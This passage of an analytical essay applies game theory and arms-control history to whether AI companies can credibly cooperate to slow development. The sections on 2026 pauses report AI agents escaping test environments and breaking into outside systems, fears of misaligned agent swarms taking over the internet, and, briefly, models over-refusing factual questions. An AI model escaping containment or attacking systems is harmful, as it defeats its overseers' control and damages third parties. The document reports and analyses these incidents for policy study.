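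There are two main rival explanations. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that economic decline left the Soviet Union with little choice but to retreat. Others credit Reagan's military build-up and firmness, as the deterrence model would suggest.

These explanations are mostly about why Gorbachev made the concessions, while Kydd's is about why the concessions ended Western mistrust, so both could be right. But if a hostile leader would also have had to retreat, the concessions were weaker evidence of Soviet intentions than they seemed. They would still have made the West safer, because an army with fewer tanks near the border is less dangerous whatever its leaders want. It is hard to say how much of the West's relief came from trusting Gorbachev and how much from seeing that his country was weaker.

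The case also shows that reassurance may harm the side that offers it. The Soviet Union lost its allies in 1989 and broke up in 1991. It had many other troubles, but a leader deciding whether to copy Gorbachev would have reason to hesitate.

### When one-sided steps fail

A greedy rival may accept a concession and give nothing back. From 1958 the Americans, British and Soviets observed an informal halt to nuclear tests. In September 1961 the Soviets broke it with a large series of explosions that they must have been preparing for months. The Americans resumed testing within weeks and lost little by waiting. An actor can recover from conceding to a greedy rival if it keeps the early steps small and can still respond, as Osgood advised, but giving up its only defence would be too great a risk.

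A peaceful actor's concessions may also fail because the rival explains them away. If B thinks a hostile A would make a concession 95 percent of the time, the concession lowers B's estimate of the chance that A is hostile only from 80 to 79 percent. When the Soviets announced in 1956 that they would cut their forces by 1.2 million men, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs. By that reasoning, he could have read either an increase or a cut as a threat.

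Other signals go unnoticed. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, points out that policymakers have to sort through an overwhelming amount of often conflicting information. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues that states often fail to cooperate even when their preferences are compatible. Announcing a signal in advance can help, since the rival then knows what to look for. When AI companies take safety steps alone and hope others will follow, their rivals may also miss the signal.

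Cooperation is hardest to sustain when nobody can respond to a defection. If two selfish players know that round ten is the last, neither can be punished for defecting in it, so both do. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Axelrod avoided this problem in his second tournament by keeping players from knowing how long a match would last.

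Near the end of a race, the chance of another round falls while the reward for getting ahead grows. With the payoffs used earlier, tit for tat can sustain cooperation if there is at least a 50 percent chance of another round. If the reward for exploiting a cooperator rises from 1 to 1.4, that chance must be at least 90 percent. If the reward rises above 1.5, tit for tat can't sustain cooperation even when another round is certain.

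Schelling suggested dividing a large bargain into many small ones, so that neither side gains much by cheating on any one of them and both still have something to lose. Rivals who are disarming can do this by destroying missiles in batches. Rivals racing to develop a technology can do it only if the technology advances in steps small enough for each side to see what the other has done and respond. If a single step would give one side a decisive lead, they have to reach an agreement before either can take it.

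## What AI companies have done when cooperation was costly

AI companies have praised cooperation for about a decade, but praise requires no sacrifice. A company gives better evidence of a cooperative disposition when it gives up something it would otherwise have kept, such as revenue, a lead, a secret or the freedom to change course. According to the theory of costly signals, this evidence is strongest when a ruthless company would have refused to make the same sacrifice.

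A company can give something up to cooperate without slowing the race, for example by letting inspectors in while it works as fast as before. It can also slow down for purely selfish reasons. So what the company gave up and whether development slowed both matter.

### Companies founded on distrust

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), the founders thought a nonprofit would be more trustworthy than a profit-seeking company like Google.

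OpenAI's founders didn't fully trust each other. In a 2017 email that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, his co-founders agreed with him that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind might create an "AGI dictatorship". They added that they didn't want a structure in which Musk could become the dictator.

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with several colleagues at the end of 2020, and they founded Anthropic because they wanted a company that put more weight on safety. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, started xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever, another founder, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

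Some of these founders gave up a lot, and each could sincerely say that the existing developers weren't careful enough, but their new companies added competitors to the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams makes a disaster more likely if all of them are equally hostile and equally tempted to cut safety. A new company helps only if its example or research makes the others more careful by enough to outweigh the extra competition.

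Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that Anthropic has used what he calls a "race to the top" to interest other companies in responsible practices. When a recruit joins because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

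Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic makes others join both the race to the top and the race to superintelligence. That does more harm than good if even the most careful company is not nearly careful enough. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic, but founding rival companies has clearly not slowed development.

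In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter asking developers to pause training of the most powerful AI systems for six months. No leading developer paused, and Musk registered xAI the same month he signed the letter.

### A promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with good values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, making the same point: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

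A company that meant this promise would have an enmity of about zero towards a careful rival, which could then take more precautions. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival was careful enough and close enough, and that is difficult to judge when the rival's founders left OpenAI because they distrusted it. There is no public record of OpenAI applying the promise to anyone, so the promise has not yet required OpenAI to give anything up or changed the speed of development.

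A year later, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then working with OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition may lead companies to invest too little in safety even when all of them would prefer to invest more. They named five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that others will cooperate, a large shared gain if everyone does, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small advantage from exploiting the others, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates.

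The stag hunt used earlier shows how these fit together. With the usual letters for the payoffs, a company should cooperate if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is at least

(*P* − *S*) / ((*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*)).

Trust is the company's own estimate of that chance. The other four factors lower the estimate it needs:

| Change to the stag hunt | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
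| Mutual cooperation is worth 1.5 instead of 1 | 33% |
| Cooperating alone costs 0.25 instead of 0.5 | 33% |
| Exploiting a cooperator is worth 0.25 instead of 0.5 | 40% |
| Mutual defection costs 0.25 instead of nothing | 33% |

Askell and colleagues suggest that companies should correct mistaken beliefs about AI's risks, work together on shared problems, open themselves to oversight and reward good conduct. These steps require payoffs close to those of a stag hunt, but they don't require companies to like each other.

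### Safety pledges under competition

Anthropic chose restraint over a possible competitive advantage early on. It trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, though a release could have made the company famous. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took most of the public's attention. Anthropic held Claude back for most of a year and released it in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

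Some people expected this restraint to last. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that Amodei gave the investor Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", though it adds that Anthropic never firmly promised this in public. ChatGPT's success had shown that a company holding back alone mostly let a competitor take the market, and by 2024 Anthropic was releasing models that beat its competitors' on many tests.

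In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then on controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received that much. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned that month and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Axios reported. OpenAI broke up the team. Keeping the promise would have meant using scarce chips for safety instead of new products, and there is no sign that the promise slowed OpenAI down.

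In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In May 2025 it kept a related promise by releasing Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological or chemical weapons. But in February 2026 it dropped its pledge to stop training. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

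Other companies have also cited competition as a reason to loosen their commitments. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards. In February 2025, Google removed a promise not to build AI for weapons, citing global competition. OpenAI had also limited its investors' profits since 2019, with anything above the limit going to its nonprofit. It gave up the limit in 2025, and Altman said the limit had suited a world with one dominant AGI effort but not one with many. The limit had worked a little like a windfall clause, which is meant to ease competition, yet competition was the reason given for removing it.

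These explanations make sense in a stag hunt, where a hunter who stays at his post alone goes hungry. But they also mean that the least careful company can set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's clause describes what happens if a rival lowers its standards, but contains no matching commitment if the rival raises them. Pledges matter most in a race when competition is intense, so a pledge that companies abandon at that point is of little use.

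### Cooperation that cost little

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for signs of dangerous behaviour and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 reasoning model behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but that two older OpenAI models were too willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions rather than risk being wrong.

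OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond statements of support by each letting the other publish unflattering findings about its models. But the models were already on sale, so neither company gave up a secret or delayed a release. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms, but still allowed access for safety testing. The companies could cooperate on safety while competing for business, but they did not change how fast they developed AI.

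In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). All three companies also signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, along with banks, software companies and others. Everyone who signed gains from better defences without having to slow down. Agreements like these may build trust for harder ones, but a company that cared only about winning could sign them too.

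### Two pauses at OpenAI

The clearest slowdown began in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities, and slowed work on it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives these two developments as the reasons for stronger security, monitoring and alignment research. The company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

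OpenAI paused a second time after another agent got past the new security and out of its test environment on 20 September (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The pause covered training and testing of its newest models but not ChatGPT or other public products. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) adds that OpenAI abandoned the training run involved and planned to start a new one with more safeguards.

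OpenAI did slow down in this case. It later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and there is no reason to doubt this, since not all of its rivals stopped. It is harder to say what the pauses show about the company's disposition, because a ruthless company might also stop a training run whose agents were attacking its own infrastructure. The slowdown was also temporary, and people outside OpenAI were using GPT-6 Astra by the autumn.

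Anthropic had its own incidents, in which Claude models reached real outside systems during security tests. 北京商报 reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze some of its training environments and paused non-essential training. This was a real sacrifice of product work, but Anthropic presumably decided which training was essential, so we can infer less about how fast its main models improved.

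### Rivals call for a slowdown

On 9 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that companies might need to slow down as AI did more of the research and became harder to monitor (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). More than a thousand employees of AI companies had made a similar appeal in July. Amodei (2026) then wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models.

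He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face incident had also convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents that was just as misaligned could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

Amodei thought the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He argued that today's models are capable enough to study, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic promised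 to take only the first of these steps on its own.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called that step a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. Musk and Hassabis also said that development needed to slow down. Hassabis had said in January that he would support a pause if every competitor joined.

These statements are weak evidence if judged by how much the companies sacrificed. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a company that slows down only when its rivals do gives up much less than one that slows down alone. But if the race is a stag hunt, cooperation doesn't require a company to sacrifice its own interests, and statements like these can help by raising each company's estimate that the others will cooperate. Public statements changed within days, but it is too early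 to tell whether development will be slower as a result.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results.

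The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), though according to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Trump planned a board of about ten people to oversee the accord. Amodei said at the White House that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

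These steps don't limit how fast a company may develop AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the president combined the accord with support for building data centres quickly, which would speed development up. It is too early to judge the audits, but they could still matter if they turn out to be strict and public, because a company that knows its rivals are being careful has less reason to skip precautions.

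### Outside evaluators and what they found

Anthropic acted on its promise, announcing in October that six employees of METR, the nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic can remove some confidential information from their reports but cannot veto them. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can also redact information and ask for delays.

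METR had already worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen employees, studied internal data and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

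This does not prove that Amodei's call for pacing was insincere, because METR compared the period since October 2025 with earlier years, and nearly all of its evidence comes from before September's statements. But it shows how large a slowdown would have to be to return progress to its earlier pace. If progress is twice as fast as before, a company that cut its speed by a third would still be moving a third faster than it used to.

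The evaluators affected what the public learned. In August, Anthropic had said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic was less sure and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the danger from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models.

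METR published these findings two weeks before Anthropic sold its shares to the public. A company that cared only about the sale would hardly have given METR access, so granting it passes the test. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

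That reason may be both honest and self-serving, since publishing a faster way to build AI would speed up everyone and also end Anthropic's lead. Either way, rivals still have to take METR's word for much of what happens inside Anthropic. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrets of this kind make pacing harder to sustain. Evaluators have so far told outsiders more about AI companies without visibly changing how fast those companies develop AI.

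### An offer and a counter-offer

In late November, OpenAI proposed a way to judge when AI development is moving too fast. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested that companies use perplexity to set common limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it is trained on enormous amounts of writing.

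At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower values are better for both measures. A model that always gives the right token a 10 percent chance has a loss of 2.3 and a perplexity of 10, while one that always gives it a 20 percent chance has a loss of 1.6 and a perplexity of 5.

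Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, which had been secret. He acknowledged that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), but he thought that shared safety measures were more urgent. METR calculated from the data that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, so the disclosure also revealed that OpenAI was accelerating.

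On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. But Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

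In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had already suggested that developers might agree to cap how much AI capability could grow each year, but no cap followed. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their warning that superintelligence would have "power beyond any technology yet created". The new element in 2026 is a proposed measure backed by a company's own data.

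Anthropic answered Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve, saying that he was "responding in kind", and offered to work on shared measures. He then explained why loss alone would make a bad limit. It misses everything a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability:

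| Comparison | Loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | GPT-4.5's is lower | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also thinks a company could easily cheat by changing its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. And a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He would also track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

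The objections are sensible, though a company that wanted to avoid any limit could also keep finding faults in every measure. Kaplan offered alternatives and shared data that Anthropic had kept private, which is evidence against that reading. Two rivals have each given up something small and invited the other to go further, much as Osgood recommended for governments. But a limit doesn't restrict a company until it is low enough to stop a model that the company wants to build. Neither company has agreed to such a limit yet, so it is too early to tell whether either would.

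### Shares, resignations and feuds

On 19 November Anthropic sold shares worth about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported. The sale strengthened the incentives against slowing down, because investors who pay that much expect growth and employees who own shares have more to lose from a slowdown. The money can also buy a great deal of computing power. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public good against profit but doesn't require them to slow down. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. That may be a sacrifice, but companies delay share sales for many reasons.

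Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead to follow its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company only sometimes does the right thing when that puts it at a disadvantage, and its record on its pledges supports his view.

Some employees have made clearer sacrifices. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left soon afterwards and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. People who leave well-paid jobs to criticize their employers are more believable than companies issuing press releases, though other employees with the same information stayed. ABC News notes that the leaders called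 for a slowdown after Coxon resigned, so his resignation may have influenced what they said.

The leaders also kept quarrelling. Altman had called Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements dishonest in February. Altman (2026) warned in *Our principles* of a future in which a few hold power, and in remarks covered by TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* he worried about AI controlled by a few powerful companies. Many people took this as a reference to Amodei. Weeks later, Altman praised Amodei's plan. Personal dislike evidently did not prevent cooperation that required little sacrifice, but it could matter more once an agreement requires one side to risk its lead by trusting the other.

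### Are the companies protecting themselves?

Sceptics see the whole campaign as no evidence of good faith, since even the most reckless company would like its rivals to slow down. Kitson reports that Trump has dismissed warnings of existential danger as fabrications. A company that describes its own product as dangerously powerful is also advertising it, and Quartz read an earlier essay by Amodei partly as a "positioning statement".

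This explains the companies' statements better than their conduct. OpenAI's pauses, the loss figures and METR's access all required some sacrifice. But the sceptics are right that none of these requires a company to stay slow once it has fixed its own problems.

Some also suspect that the leaders want rules that keep out newcomers. Whether a limit would do this depends on its form. Suppose a leader has a capability of 100, a challenger has 70, and both gain 20 a year. If a rule halves everyone's speed, the gap stays at 30. If it halves only the leader's speed, the challenger catches up in three years. So a rule that slows everyone protects the leaders, while one that applies only above a high threshold lets challengers catch up.

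At least on paper, OpenAI's proposal would slow the leading companies more than smaller ones, because a company far below a capability limit could continue at full speed. But audits and risk reports cost a small company a larger share of its income, so the leaders may gain from them even if they are also good for safety. Legislators could reduce this advantage by exempting companies whose models are far from the frontier.

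### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to release better products more slowly looks a lot like a cartel's agreement to limit output, and good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument because it would not accept that competition itself was the danger.

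Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious of cooperation between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme, which they had presented as cooperation for the public good, to delay devices that reduced pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. A pact among AI companies could similarly slow safety work that one of them would otherwise have used to win customers.

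Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need the government's support. Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, and Lehane compares the companies to airlines, which have shared safety information for decades. Both positions can be right, because the legal risk depends on the kind of coordination. Companies can usually exchange test results, publish their own loss figures or pause alone without much legal risk, but an agreement on a maximum speed of development is far more legally doubtful.

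Kitson describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would create a narrow antitrust exemption for companies to share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. The exemption would not cover an agreement to limit the speed of development. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* therefore combines action by the companies with government measures that change incentives and help with monitoring. A law that imposed the limit would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal.

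Until then, antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint limit, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. A company may still publish its own limit, say what evidence would make it stop, and let evaluators report whether it stopped.
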